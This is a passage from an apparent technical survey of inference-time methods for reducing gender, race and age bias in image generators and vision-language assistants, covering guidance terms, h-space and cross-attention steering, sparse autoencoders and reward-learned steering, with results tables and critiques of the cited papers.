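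To see where the damage occurs, Teo and colleagues examined the cross-attention maps in Stable Diffusion, which show how strongly each token influences each part of the picture. They tested smiling and high cheekbones because ordinary words describe these attributes well enough to provide a comparison. With the learned tokens, attention went to scattered areas and backgrounds, and even "of" and "a" became unusually active. By step 15 of 50, ordinary words had produced the outline of a face, while the learned tokens had produced an unrelated shape.

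They then switched prompts partway through generation. The pictures were still damaged when the learned tokens came first and ordinary words second, but were good when the order was reversed. This is good evidence that the tokens disturb the early denoising steps, when the overall layout forms, and are mostly harmless later.

FairQueue uses the unmodified prompt for roughly the first fifth of the denoising steps and ITI-GEN's learned tokens afterwards. It also scales up the attention on those tokens to compensate for introducing them late. For high cheekbones, the distance from equal shares fell from 0.318 with ITI-GEN to 0.005 with FairQueue, and FID improved from 86.4 to 79.7. For gender, the distance was 0.006 with both methods, and for eyeglasses it rose from 0.014 to 0.025. For combinations of gender and skin tone, the distance fell from 0.166 to 0.116, and FID also improved.

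The delay can reduce gender balance, since apparent gender can also form early. Balance deteriorated markedly when Teo and colleagues switched to the learned tokens later than a fifth of the way through generation. In Fu and colleagues' test on Stable Diffusion 3, FairQueue reached a gender score of only 0.197, against 0.167 for the unmodified generator. However, Teo and colleagues designed FairQueue for separate cross-attention maps, which Stable Diffusion 3 lacks.

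ITI-GEN trains its tokens in advance on labelled images, leaving the generator's weights fixed, and FairQueue reuses those tokens. FairImagen only needs to fit a projection matrix to labelled prompts, while Weak Guidance and Embedding Arithmetic encode a few phrases and subtract the resulting embeddings. Text Embedding Steering needs no advance training, but it runs gradient descent for every image.

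### From images to video

Text-to-video generators use the same kinds of text encoder, so embedding edits can carry over to them. In *FAIRT2V*, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this on Open-Sora, an open video generator. They scored how far CLIP's embeddings of neutral occupation prompts lean towards either gender. In 100 videos for each of four occupations, the gender shares followed these scores, with mostly men for "CEO" and "doctor" and mostly women for "nurse" and "teacher". They conclude that the text encoder is the main source of the skew. The match across four occupations can't establish that, because the video generator could have learned the same associations from its own training data.

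FairT2V neutralises a prompt's embedding by encoding a male and a female version of the prompt and replacing the original embedding with a point on the arc between them. If the original leans male, the new point lies closer to the female version. The generator starts with the new embedding and later returns to the original, because keeping the edit throughout can cause flicker or make a person's appearance change between frames. Under FairT2V's formula, the first phase always covers at least half of the denoising steps.

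Zhong and colleagues report that gender skew fell substantially with little loss of video quality. Sampling a group for each video would probably work as well, since in their tests the people shown consistently matched the word "male" or "female" in the prompt.

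## Steering the image generator while it denoises

Most edits to a prompt or its embedding are made before denoising starts, and the generator can still revert to its default demographic group afterwards. Other representation interventions act inside the main network during denoising. They change either the noise the network predicts or the intermediate vectors its layers compute.

### Extra guidance terms

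Classifier-free guidance already exaggerates the difference between the prediction with the prompt and the prediction without it. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Diffusion*, add a further term γ:

ε̂ = ε(x_t, ∅) + w [ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t, ∅)] + γ

Leaving out some refinements, the term for gender is

γ = s [ε(x_t, "female person") − ε(x_t, "male person")]

where s sets the strength. This pushes the picture towards a woman and away from a man. For each image, the software flips a fair coin and reverses the sign of s on tails. An operator who wanted a 70–30 split would use a weighted coin. The user's prompt stays as it was, and a lookup table lists the occupations that need correcting.

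Friedrich and colleagues generated 250 pictures for each of about 150 occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.5. They grouped the occupations by which gender was more common in the training images. In both groups, the median share of women ended up between 46% and 54%. They report that some occupations still varied, which a median doesn't show. "Dishwasher" failed because the prompt "the face of a dishwasher" mostly produced pictures of the kitchen appliance.

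The wording of γ affects the results. They were worse when γ pushed towards one gender without pushing away from the other, and when it included "gender" or "non-binary person", terms that Stable Diffusion seems to handle poorly. The main version of γ changed the person's apparent gender but kept the picture's composition. In the one example that Friedrich and colleagues compare, adding "female" to the prompt changed the whole picture.

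Later papers often misdescribe Fair Diffusion, which steers generation with a guidance term. *Balancing Act* (Parihar, Bhat and colleagues, 2024) says it adds attribute expressions to the prompt. *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) lists it under fine-tuning, although it changes no weights. Chen and colleagues class it as a prompt method and test only a version that appends instructions to the prompt. Image quality collapsed in their test on Stable Diffusion 3, but that result applies to the appended instructions, not to the guidance term.

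DeCoDi, the method that Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models*, uses a similar term without the coin:

ε̂ = ε(x_t, ∅) + w [ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t, ∅) − γ]

γ = s [ε(x_t, b) − ε(x_t, ∅)] + momentum

The text b describes the over-represented group. For nurses, it is a long list from GPT-4o that includes "woman", "long hair", "makeup" and "apron". Momentum carries over some of the push from earlier steps, and the whole term takes effect only after a short warm-up.

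DeCoDi pushes every image away from the same group, so it tends to reverse a skew instead of removing it. Two people labelled 1,200 SDXL images without knowing which ones DeCoDi had altered, and the table combines their labels.

| Request | Over-represented group | Share before | Share with DeCoDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Women | 99.5% | 13.0% |
| Firefighter | White people | 88.5% | 11.3% |
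| CEO | Elderly people | 55.8% | 0.5% |

The nurses' fairness score rose only from 0.01 to 0.26, and 87.5% of the CEOs became young. Kupssinskü and colleagues acknowledge that the CEO pictures were about as skewed as before, in a different direction. Altering a random half of the pictures with DeCoDi would probably have fixed most of this. These figures imply that about 56% of the nurses would then have been women and 50% of the firefighters white.

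DeCoDi also changed attributes it was not meant to change. Correcting images of nurses for gender raised the share of elderly nurses from 2% to 33.5%. Kupssinskü and colleagues suspect that the generator's latent space entangles gender with age, but the wording of their list for nurses may be enough to explain the shift. The list contains "young female", which pushed the images away from youth as well. The corrected firefighters were also harder to classify by race. The two annotators agreed on 96% of the original pictures and 74% of the altered ones, perhaps because some altered faces mixed features of several groups.

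### The U-Net's bottleneck

In generators with a U-Net, the narrow middle layer is a convenient place to intervene. Researchers call its activation space h-space. Adding one vector there can make a face smile, and a linear classifier can predict a person's apparent gender from these activations while the image is still noisy.

Parihar and colleagues use such a classifier for distribution guidance, which steers a whole batch of pictures at once:

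1. Denoise N pictures together.
2. For each picture i, let the classifier estimate the probability p_i that it will show a woman.
3. Average these probabilities to get the batch's expected share of women, p̂.
4. Measure the distance L between p̂ and the target share, and move each picture's h-space vector h_i in the direction that reduces L:

h_i ← h_i − η ∂L/∂h_i

Here η is the strength. An alternative is to assign each picture a gender in advance and steer it towards that gender, but Parihar and colleagues found that this damages some pictures. They sorted pictures of women by their distance from the classifier's dividing line and steered them all towards "male". Pictures near the line changed cleanly, while those far from it came out distorted.

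Distribution guidance, the batch version, avoids this because its gradients mostly change the undecided pictures. With a preset assignment, the push on a picture is proportional to 1 minus the probability of its assigned gender. A picture assigned "male" that has a 99% chance of showing a woman therefore gets a push of 0.99, nearly the largest possible. In distribution guidance, the push is proportional to p_i(1 − p_i), which is 0.25 for an undecided picture and 0.01 for the 99% one.

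Parihar and colleagues measure skew by the straight-line distance between the average group shares and equal shares. For two groups, this distance runs from 0 to 0.71. On a face-only generator, the distance for gender was 0.178 without guidance, 0.113 with preset assignments and 0.049 with distribution guidance.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, distribution guidance reduced the distance for a generic person from 0.317 to 0.024, roughly from a 72–28 split to 52–48. But preset assignments reached 0.026 with almost the same image quality, so steering the batch had almost no advantage. For firefighters, Fair Diffusion did better than distribution guidance, with a distance of 0.036 compared with 0.093.

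The method also needs a batch of images. With a single image and a target of one half, L is smallest when the classifier assigns equal probability to man and woman, so the guidance would favour an ambiguous face. Consistent with this, FID was worse for batches of two (60.1) than for batches of eight (about 50).

This method also requires training a classifier beforehand. One trained on celebrity photographs did not work on Stable Diffusion, so Parihar and colleagues generated 10,000 pictures of men and women to train another.

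Li, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, avoid the classifier. They generate pictures from "a photo of a female face" and add noise to them. The frozen generator then has to predict that noise from the prompt "a photo of a face", with a vector c added in h-space. They adjust only c, to minimise the error:

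c* = argmin Σ ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, "a photo of a face", c)‖²

Li and colleagues learn a steering vector for each group, which shifts the output towards an attribute when added to the model's internal activations. To learn a vector for gender, they use pictures that show gender and remove any mention of it from the prompt, so the error falls most when the vector supplies that missing information. For each new picture, they pick one of the learned vectors at random and add it at every denoising step. A vector learned with the word "person" also works for "doctor".

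In Gaintseva and colleagues' comparison, these vectors reduced the underrepresentation of women but not of men. The share of women among CEOs rose from 3% to 45%, but the share of men fell in all four occupations where women were the majority, for example from 22% to 8% among teachers. Apparently, the "male" vector was too weak or encoded something besides gender.

A single vector can mix several features, which sparse autoencoders can help separate. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. An operator can turn each feature up or down individually. DiffLens, a 2025 method from Yingdong Shi and colleagues, uses sparse autoencoders in h-space to find and weaken the features responsible for skew.

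The h-space methods work only with a U-Net. The guidance terms in Fair Diffusion and DeCoDi are more portable because they need only the network's noise predictions.

### Balancing groups that nobody has named

Each of these methods requires someone to specify which groups to balance. Korada, Lolla and Biswas (2025) try to remove that requirement with SelfDebias, described in *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They generate 2,000 pictures for a prompt such as "a photo of a person" and train a small network to predict each picture's CLIP embedding from its h-space vector. They need this step because pictures of men and women form separate clusters in CLIP's space but not in h-space.

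An algorithm then sorts the predicted embeddings into clusters and divides large clusters into smaller ones. When the generator runs, SelfDebias estimates how much of the current batch belongs to each cluster, P_j, and compares this with a target U_j:

L = Σ P_j log(P_j / U_j)

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions match. The target gives equal shares to clusters at the same level and smaller shares to finer subdivisions. The gradient of L then adjusts the h-space vectors, as in distribution guidance.

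With two clusters, which happened to coincide with gender, the distance from equal shares fell from 0.317 to 0.009 and FID improved slightly, from 72.4 to 70.5. With more clusters, the distance fell from 0.387 to 0.237 for race and from 0.488 to 0.272 for age, but FID worsened to 87.1. Distribution guidance, which uses labelled groups, reduced the distance to 0.188 for race and 0.194 for age with much less loss of image quality (FIDs of 75.5 and 78.9).

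SelfDebias doesn't name the groups, but it can still inherit CLIP's biases because its clusters depend on what CLIP treats as similar. Korada and colleagues note that clusters may not match human categories, and some of theirs mixed people who appeared white with people who appeared Indian. SelfDebias also cannot correct the worst kind of skew, the total absence of a group, because a group that the generator never draws forms no cluster.

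The method is especially appealing for prompts where nobody knows which attribute to balance, but the evidence that it helps with them is weak. For "a peaceful moment", the number of pictures without people fell from 20 to 16 out of 32, a change that could easily be due to chance.

### Steering cross-attention

Words in the prompt influence particular parts of a picture through the cross-attention layers, which makes these layers attractive for a correction that should change only the person. If a user asks for a CEO at a desk and the pictures of female CEOs lose the desk or the suit, the set has balanced gender shares but a new stereotype. *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (Jeonghoon Park and colleagues, 2025) introduces Entanglement-Free Attention, which aims to avoid such unintended changes.

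EquiSteer, from Gaintseva and colleagues, adds steering vectors to the outputs of these layers. The vectors for gender come from 126 pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "a man on a beach" and "a woman on a beach", with a separate vector s for every layer and denoising step. No optimisation is involved. For each new picture, EquiSteer proceeds as follows:

1. At the first denoising step, take the dot product of one layer's output with s at every position in the picture, and keep the largest value.
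2. If this value exceeds a threshold for any group, treat the prompt as one that names a group and generate the picture normally.
3. Otherwise, choose a group at random.
4. At every layer and step, remove the part of the output y that lies along any group's vector, then add the chosen group's vector:

y′ = (I − UUᵀ) y + αs

5. Rescale y′ to the original length of y.

As in the CLIP methods, I − UUᵀ is a projection matrix, and the columns of U span the group directions. The strength α is the average dot product for prompts that name the group. The threshold is halfway between the averages for prompts that name a group and prompts that do not.

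In an ablation on Stable Diffusion 1.5, adding the vector alone left the average occupation 16.5 percentage points from an even gender split. Projection reduced this to 9.5 points, but it also overrode explicit requests. When the prompt said "male", only 73% of the people were men. Including the check in step 2 raised that figure to 99.5% and reduced the distance from an even split to 5.1 points. It is less obvious why the check helps with neutral prompts, where it can only switch the correction off.

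The table gives the percentage of pictures showing the less common gender, from 1,000 pictures per occupation. Weak Guidance adds a group vector to the text embedding from the end marker onwards.

| Occupation | Unmodified | Fair Diffusion | Li and colleagues | Weak Guidance | EquiSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO (women) | 3.0 | 45.2 | 44.5 | 38.9 | 48.3 |
| Doctor (women) | 8.1 | 50.2 | 50.2 | 33.4 | 50.0 |
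| Pilot (women) | 15.0 | 73.9 | 56.8 | 40.8 | 41.6 |
| Technician (women) | 0.7 | 55.3 | 34.7 | 16.4 | 37.5 |
| Fashion designer (men) | 7.8 | 33.3 | 6.7 | 45.1 | 50.4 |
| Librarian (men) | 19.4 | 30.0 | 17.4 | 42.1 | 47.3 |
| Teacher (men) | 22.2 | 20.5 | 8.1 | 49.2 | 42.1 |
| Nurse (men) | 0.7 | 16.2 | 0.4 | 3.9 | 43.2 |

EquiSteer is the only method here that brings nurses close to parity. Fair Diffusion steers a random half of the pictures towards "male", so if that half contained no more women than the original 15%, women could make up at most 57.5% of its pilots. Its result is above that limit, so either guidance towards men sometimes has the opposite effect or this version of the method differs from the original.

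The results also hold on newer generators. The average distance from an even split fell from 38.1 to 7.5 points on SDXL and from 47.3 to 9.7 on SANA, a transformer that still has cross-attention layers. But with the prompts and occupations from Fu and colleagues' FairImagen tests, SDXL's gender split was within one point of even when all occupations were pooled, while the average occupation was about 18 points from even. Random variation in small image sets would explain some of that gap, though perhaps not all.

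EquiSteer balanced race well and body type less well. On SDXL, the average distance from equal shares fell from 17.2 to 4.2 points for race and from 31.7 to 22.0 for body type. Gaintseva and colleagues counted groups with CLIP, which they argue understates the change in body type. When GPT-4o labelled the same kind of pictures, the body-type distance fell from 25.7 to 9.8 points.

The evidence that EquiSteer leaves the background and clothing unchanged is weaker. Gaintseva and colleagues describe their control as spatially aware, but the formula adds the same vector at every position, including the desk and the wall. They list steering only the relevant region as future work. Their example pictures keep the scene mostly intact, and CLIPScore on ordinary captions barely changed (26.42 before and 26.63 after), but neither result measures how much the clothing changed.

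The prompt check also has limits. Its thresholds come from prompts with explicit words such as "male", so a title like "the Pope" might not trigger it. It also applies a single result to the whole image, so in "a female doctor and a pilot", the word "female" could switch off the correction for the pilot too. EquiSteer's weakest result, a reduction on SANA from 29.5 to 15.5 points, came on prompts with several people or a more complex composition.

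### Finding the layers that matter in a transformer

FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 have neither a bottleneck nor separate cross-attention, so Chen and colleagues' method, FairFlow, starts with causal tracing to find where to intervene. They take two prompts that differ only in demographic group, such as "a male doctor" and "a female doctor", and run the generator on both from the same noise. Then they run the male prompt again, but replace one layer's contribution to the image features with that layer's contribution from the female run. They do this only early in denoising, from t = 1.0 to t = 0.7.

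The score for layer l is

C(l) = 1 − LPIPS(altered picture, female picture)

LPIPS uses a neural network to measure how different two pictures look. A high C(l) means changing this one layer brought the result close to the picture of the female doctor. Averaged over gender and race prompts, the scores for FLUX.1-dev had clear peaks at layers 2, 18, 26 and 54. The peaks were less distinct in Stable Diffusion 3, where Chen and colleagues chose the six layers with high scores: 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22. They call the selected layers "semantic binding hubs".

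Chen and colleagues infer from the attention patterns that early hubs set the coarse layout, middle hubs (such as layer 18 in FLUX.1-dev) draw most heavily on the word that names the group, and late hubs spread the result across the picture. Layer 26 doesn't fit this pattern because its attention is weak, and they can only suggest that later layers process what it contributes.

The tracing score uses LPIPS, which measures overall resemblance rather than gender, so a layer that copies the pose or lighting of the female picture would also score well. This may partly explain why layout layers rank so high. A score from an attribute classifier would have been more specific.

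### Learning the vectors and adding them

FairFlow learns one steering vector c_l for each group and each hub. Training compares a run on the plain or opposite prompt, with the vectors added, against a run on the prompt that names the desired group. Let ĥ_l and h_l* be the image features at hub l in the steered and target runs, and let ô and o* be the final predictions at that denoising step. With n hubs, the loss for one example is

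L = (1/n) Σ ‖ĥ_l − h_l*‖² + 0.2 ‖ô − o*‖² + 0.01 (1/n) Σ ‖c_l‖²

The first term makes the features at the hubs resemble those in the target run. The second does the same for the network's output, so that the whole picture develops in the right direction. The last term penalises long vectors. Without it, the vectors tend to capture accidental differences between the two runs, such as in background or lighting.

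When the generator is in use, FairFlow adds the vectors only at the hubs, only to the image features and only in the same early window:

ĥ_l = h_l + αc_l

h̃_l = (‖h_l‖ / ‖ĥ_l‖) ĥ_l

The second formula restores the original length. For example, if h_l = (3, 4) and αc_l = (5, 2), the sum is (8, 6), which has length 10. Halving it gives (4, 3), which has the same length as h_l, 5, but a new direction. Later layers then receive features of the size they normally handle. The operator controls the group shares by choosing how often to apply each group's vectors.

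Chen and colleagues train these vectors on prompts for 30 occupations, with 30 passes through the data for FLUX.1-dev and 100 for Stable Diffusion 3. The generator's own weights stay fixed, so FairFlow is still an inference-time intervention, but it is not training-free. Distribution guidance, SelfDebias and Li and colleagues' vectors are not training-free either.

Chen and colleagues tested the design choices on Stable Diffusion 3 with 100 other occupations. The table shows fairness scores, and its last column gives the MUSIQ image-quality score for the combined setting.

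| Version | Gender | Race | Gender and race | MUSIQ, gender and race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified generator | 0.113 | 0.176 | 0.156 | 0.749 |
| Raw feature differences as vectors | 0.090 | 0.183 | 0.134 | 0.748 |
| Random layers | 0.430 | 0.506 | 0.398 | 0.743 |
| Bottom layers only | 0.303 | 0.290 | 0.310 | 0.744 |
| Lower strength | 0.467 | 0.396 | 0.414 | 0.701 |
| Higher strength | 0.621 | 0.598 | 0.336 | 0.551 |
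| FairFlow | 0.597 | 0.656 | 0.494 | 0.670 |

Steering with the raw differences between the two runs had almost no effect. Chen and colleagues conclude that optimisation is necessary, but EquiSteer works with unoptimised vectors. The raw vectors may simply have been too weak, since the quality scores hardly changed either.

Steering too strongly lowers image quality. For gender alone, it raised fairness slightly, from 0.597 to 0.621, but lowered the MUSIQ image-quality score from 0.739 to 0.656. In the combined setting, it lowered both fairness and quality.

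Steering random layers instead of the hubs achieved between 65% and 72% of FairFlow's improvement in fairness, and in the combined setting it kept image quality much higher. A better comparison would have increased the steering strength at the random layers until image quality matched FairFlow's. The hubs are probably better places to intervene, but the ablation doesn't show that control over gender and race is confined to them.

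### Whether text edits miss skew that forms in the image network

Chen and colleagues argue that edits to the prompt or its embedding can miss skew that arises later, in the main network. In Stable Diffusion 3, neutral text features drift towards the stereotyped group, which supports part of this argument. FairFlow reversed that drift by steering only the image features.

Text edits may still be able to control the outcome. An edit that names a group gives the network a clear signal, and the evidence suggests that the images usually match the group named. On Stable Diffusion 3, Fu and colleagues' group terms scored higher on gender than FairFlow did in a similar test (0.732 against 0.597), and *Embedding Arithmetic* came close to an even split on FLUX.1-dev with text-side changes alone. In Chen and colleagues' own test on Stable Diffusion 3, Weak Guidance slightly outscored FairFlow when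 both corrected gender and race together (0.508 against 0.494), with better prompt fidelity and image quality.

FairFlow's training procedure also suggests that words in the prompt can override the skew in the image network. Its vectors are trained to imitate runs in which the prompt names the desired group, and those runs would not be useful targets if naming the group could not override the skew.

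The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that some text edits are too weak for strongly skewed occupations and that acting inside the network can help there, as EquiSteer's result for nurses suggests. FairFlow also did much better than the text-side methods in its comparison on FLUX.1-dev, but those methods differ from it in strength, in the number of steps they affect and in whether they name a group at all. To isolate the effect of where the intervention acts, researchers would have to apply the same group signal once through the text and once at the hubs, adjusting the strengths until the pictures were equally good.

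## Interventions on assistants that answer in text

A vision-language assistant is a language model that takes images as input and answers in text. Bias appears in what it writes about the person in an image, such as a caption that calls a female doctor a nurse, a judgement that a stranger looks arrogant, or a lower salary estimate. An assistant is biased in this sense if its answer changes when only the person's apparent gender or race changes. Because the person is already in the image, there is no need to balance how often each group appears.

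Some answers, however, should depend on a person's gender. A blind user who asks what someone looks like may want to know the person's gender, and an intervention that hides gender from the assistant altogether would prevent it from telling them.

Most assistants have three parts. An image encoder, often CLIP's, turns the picture into a few hundred vectors called visual tokens. A small connecting network converts these into the format the language model uses. The language model combines them with the question and computes a probability for each possible next word. An intervention can change the instructions, the visual tokens, the language model's activations or the word probabilities.

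### Changing only the person

*GenderBias-VL* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is a counterfactual test built from generated pictures of people at work. An editing model changed each person's gender and kept most other details. The assistant then had to choose between two similar occupations, one male-dominated and one female-dominated, such as chief executive and executive secretary. The test has 34,581 question pairs covering 177 occupations.

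For pictures of people in occupation o, the measure is the average change in the probability of the correct answer:

bias(o) = average of [P(o | man) − P(o | woman)]

For a male-dominated occupation m paired with a female-dominated occupation f, the two values combine into

B = ½ [bias(m) − bias(f)]

Suppose an assistant gives "chief executive" a probability of 0.9 for a male executive and 0.6 for a female one. It gives "executive secretary" 0.5 for a male secretary and 0.8 for a female one. The biases are 0.3 and −0.3, so B = 0.3. If B were zero, gender would make no difference on average.

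A low bias value is good only if the assistant uses the picture, since an assistant that always picked option A would have a bias of zero. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a widely studied open assistant, had an average bias of just 1.85%, but it chose correctly between two options only 52% of the time. Swapping the order of the options changed its accuracy by 96 percentage points, so it was mostly choosing by position.

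Generated pictures can also contain artefacts. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, instead started from 48 real photographs and edited only the face, producing ten combinations of race and gender for each. Their dataset, FOCUS, keeps clothing, pose and background the same. When GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other assistants compared two versions of the same person, they tended to pick the male version as the higher earner and the female version as safer to approach. A correction tuned on one question could therefore miss a bias in the opposite direction on another.

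When Gemini compared groups on income, the favoured group won about 93% of comparisons on average. Forced choices exaggerate small preferences, because a slight lean towards one face can decide every comparison. But assistants also recommended different salaries for people with identical biographies when only the face changed, and the differences were largest for CEOs.

### Twenty-two assistants and four remedies

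*Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 open assistants with 1 to 34 billion parameters. It used 5,000 photographs of real people, balanced by gender, and left out pictures that revealed a job. The questions covered 20 personality traits, 21 work skills and 40 occupations, all chosen so that a photograph could not settle the answer. The assistants could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure".

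For each question, the researchers compared the average probability of "yes" for men and for women. They counted a question as biased if a t-test found a difference at p < 0.001, and scored each assistant by its share of biased questions. This score shows how many differences are detectable, not how large they are. The men and women are also different people who may differ in clothing or expression, so the test controls for fewer differences than a counterfactual test would.

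The assistants linked negative traits such as "moody" and "arrogant" more with men. They attributed leadership and the ability to work under pressure more to men, and five other skills, including multitasking, more to women. Where they showed occupational bias, it followed the US labour market. They seldom chose "unsure", although no photograph contained the answer.

Girrbach and colleagues then tried four kinds of remedy on five of the assistants. Prompt engineering adds an instruction, such as a reminder not to judge people by their gender or race. Prompt tuning inserts 20 learned vectors at the start of the prompt. Pruning deletes the parts of the language model that contribute most to bias and least to general ability. Fine-tuning changes either all the weights in the language model's main layers or, with a technique called LoRA, a smaller set of added weights.

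Prompt tuning and fine-tuning minimise the same loss for every photograph and question:

L = |p(yes) − 0.5| + |p(no) − 0.5|

Pruning uses this loss to estimate how much each weight contributes to bias. The table gives averages over the five assistants. MMBench and MME measure general ability with pictures, and higher scores are better.

| Remedy | Biased traits | Biased skills | Biased occupations | MMBench | MME |
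|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 1,774 |
| Prompt engineering | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 1,728 |
| Prompt tuning | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 762 |
| Pruning 10% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 1,474 |
| Pruning 50% | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 864 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 1,470 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 1,532 |

Prompt tuning removed most of the measured bias and more than half of the general ability. Both results may come from training the assistant to make "yes" and "no" equally likely. The options appear under the letters A, B and C in shuffled order, so this training also pushes the assistant towards treating all letters alike. Girrbach and colleagues suspect this is why "unsure" also became more likely. MMBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so the same habit would lower the assistant's score.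 Some of the apparent fairness probably comes from the assistant no longer answering properly.

The researchers concluded that fine-tuning offers the best trade-off and that LoRA suits cases that need a milder correction. Fine-tuning halved the bias on traits and nearly eliminated it on skills and occupations in InternVL2-8B, the strongest and most biased of the five models. It made the bias worse in LLaVA-1.5-13B, the least biased. The comparison included no methods that steer the assistant's activations or remove directions from them, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning works better than those.

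### Switching off features in the image encoder

*Debiasing Large Vision-Language Models by Ablating Protected Attribute Representations* (Ratzlaff, Olson and colleagues, 2024) describes an early representation intervention for assistants, which removes attribute directions while the assistant writes. The method needs about 1,000 examples of biased output and no training. It aims to stop the assistant from mentioning protected attributes, which is a narrower goal than making its judgements equal.

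DebiasLens, which An, Jang and colleagues (2026) present in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, looks for individual features that respond to one demographic group. It uses a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that splits an activation into many separate features:

1. Train the autoencoder on the image encoder's final vectors for a collection of face photographs. This step needs no demographic labels.
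2. Use labelled photographs to find features that are active for at least 90% of one group but fail that test for every other group. Keep the feature with the highest average activation for each group.
3. When a user submits a picture, convert its vector v into features and set the selected ones to zero.
4. Rebuild a vector v̂ from the remaining features and mix it with the original:

v′ = αv̂ + (1 − α)v

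The mixing matters because the autoencoder was trained only on faces and reconstructs other content imperfectly. An and colleagues use α = 0.6 in most tests.

On InternVL2-8B, the share of questions with a gender difference fell by 40–50%, and average general performance fell by 4 to 10 points. The table shows how the trade-off changes with α on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| α | Share of biased questions | MME |
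|---|---|---|
| 0 (unmodified) | 0.62 | 1,440 |
| 0.4 | 0.53 | 1,496 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 1,454 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 1,360 |
| 1.0 | 0.41 | 1,152 |

Up to α = 0.6, the reduction in bias was modest but cost nothing on MME. Beyond that, ability fell quickly.

It is less clear that the method works by switching off gender. In an image-search test with CLIP, MaxSkew for gender, multiplied by 100, was 18.8 without the method and 13.9 with the gender features set to zero. Setting randomly chosen features to zero gave 14.1. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from passing the vector through the autoencoder, which may blur demographic and other detail. The selected features mattered more for age and race. With α = 1, age skew was 72.7 when the age features were switched off and 90.1 when random features were.

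### Rotating visual tokens

*GGSS* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead computes the demographic directions from the FOCUS faces. Since the versions of each photograph differ only in the face, the differences between their activations should mostly reflect race or gender. The strongest directions among these differences form a matrix V.

GGSS then edits every visual token separately. It splits the token h into a length r and a direction ĥ, and expresses that direction as a displacement t from the average direction. The projection (I − VVᵀ)t removes the demographic part and gives a target direction. GGSS rotates the token towards this target and restores its length:

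h′ = r · rotate(ĥ → target, by a fraction αg)

The strength α is the same for all tokens, while the gate g depends on the token:

g = 0.3 + 0.7 / (1 + e^(−5z))

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the token's demographic component exceeds the median for the calibration pictures. The value of g is 0.65 for a token at the median, 0.995 for one a standard deviation above it, and 0.305 for one a standard deviation below. The gate is meant to avoid correcting tokens that show a wall or a desk, but with these settings these tokens still receive about 30% of the full correction.

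Sun and colleagues tested four assistants on salary and education questions, choices between two versions of a person, and telling nurses from doctors. GGSS cut average bias by 55% to 90%, and accuracy on MMStar, a general test, stayed within 0.6 points of the original. They chose α on the same tests they report, which makes the results look better, but bias also fell in every held-out check.

Methods designed for CLIP did not always transfer safely to assistants that answer in text. One adaptation of BendVLM reduced Pixtral-12B's MMStar accuracy from 53.6% to 6.9%. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of adapting the method, not to a flaw in the original.

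At full strength, GGSS also makes the assistant much worse at reporting the attribute when asked, at least for close-up faces. At half strength on Qwen3-VL-4B, race recognition stayed within four points of the original, and bias on the multiple-choice questions still fell by 55% of the full-strength reduction. An operator could therefore use a moderate setting for an assistant that has to describe people.

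### Learning the steering by reward

In *DSO*, Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) use reinforcement learning to find the correction. To measure bias, they show an assistant a man and a woman with the same job and ask, for example, "Who is the doctor?" For each occupation, they subtract the rate of answers that go against the stereotype from the rate that follow it. The bias score is the average size of this gap across occupations.

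DSO changes activations h inside the language model by

h′ = h + λ(a ⊙ h + b)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Training adjusts a and b with 600 examples while the assistant's weights stay fixed. An answer earns −1 if it matches the direction the assistant currently favours for that occupation and +1 otherwise, so the reward pushes towards an even split. A penalty keeps the changes sparse, and a limit keeps the answers close to those of the original model. The operator can then choose λ for each use.

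The table compares DSO at full strength (λ = 1) with a debiasing prompt. Accuracy is measured on pairs with different jobs, where only one answer is right.

| Assistant | Bias, unmodified | Bias, prompt | Bias, DSO | Accuracy, unmodified | Accuracy, DSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 32.7% | 32.8% | 15.9% | 95.7% | 94.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.8% | 24.5% | 8.7% | 96.5% | 80.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 26.9% | 27.0% | 10.7% | 92.4% | 82.8% |
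| Gemma-3-12B | 26.5% | 27.3% | 15.0% | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 30.2% | 39.2% | 23.4% | 94.8% | 88.0% |

The intervention was too strong for some assistants at full strength. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, setting λ to 0.2 still reduced bias to 15.4% and kept accuracy at 95.7%. Two standard steering methods, which use predefined formulas instead of a reward, often left bias unchanged or increased it.

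### Averaging the answers for different groups

Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding, described in *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), combines steering with a change to the word probabilities. The method steers the visual representation of a man towards "female", or of a woman towards "male", and runs the language model on both the original and steered versions. It finds the layer where the two sets of next-word predictions differ most and combines the predictions from that layer, giving more weight to confident ones. A final filter excludes words that were implausible for the original picture.

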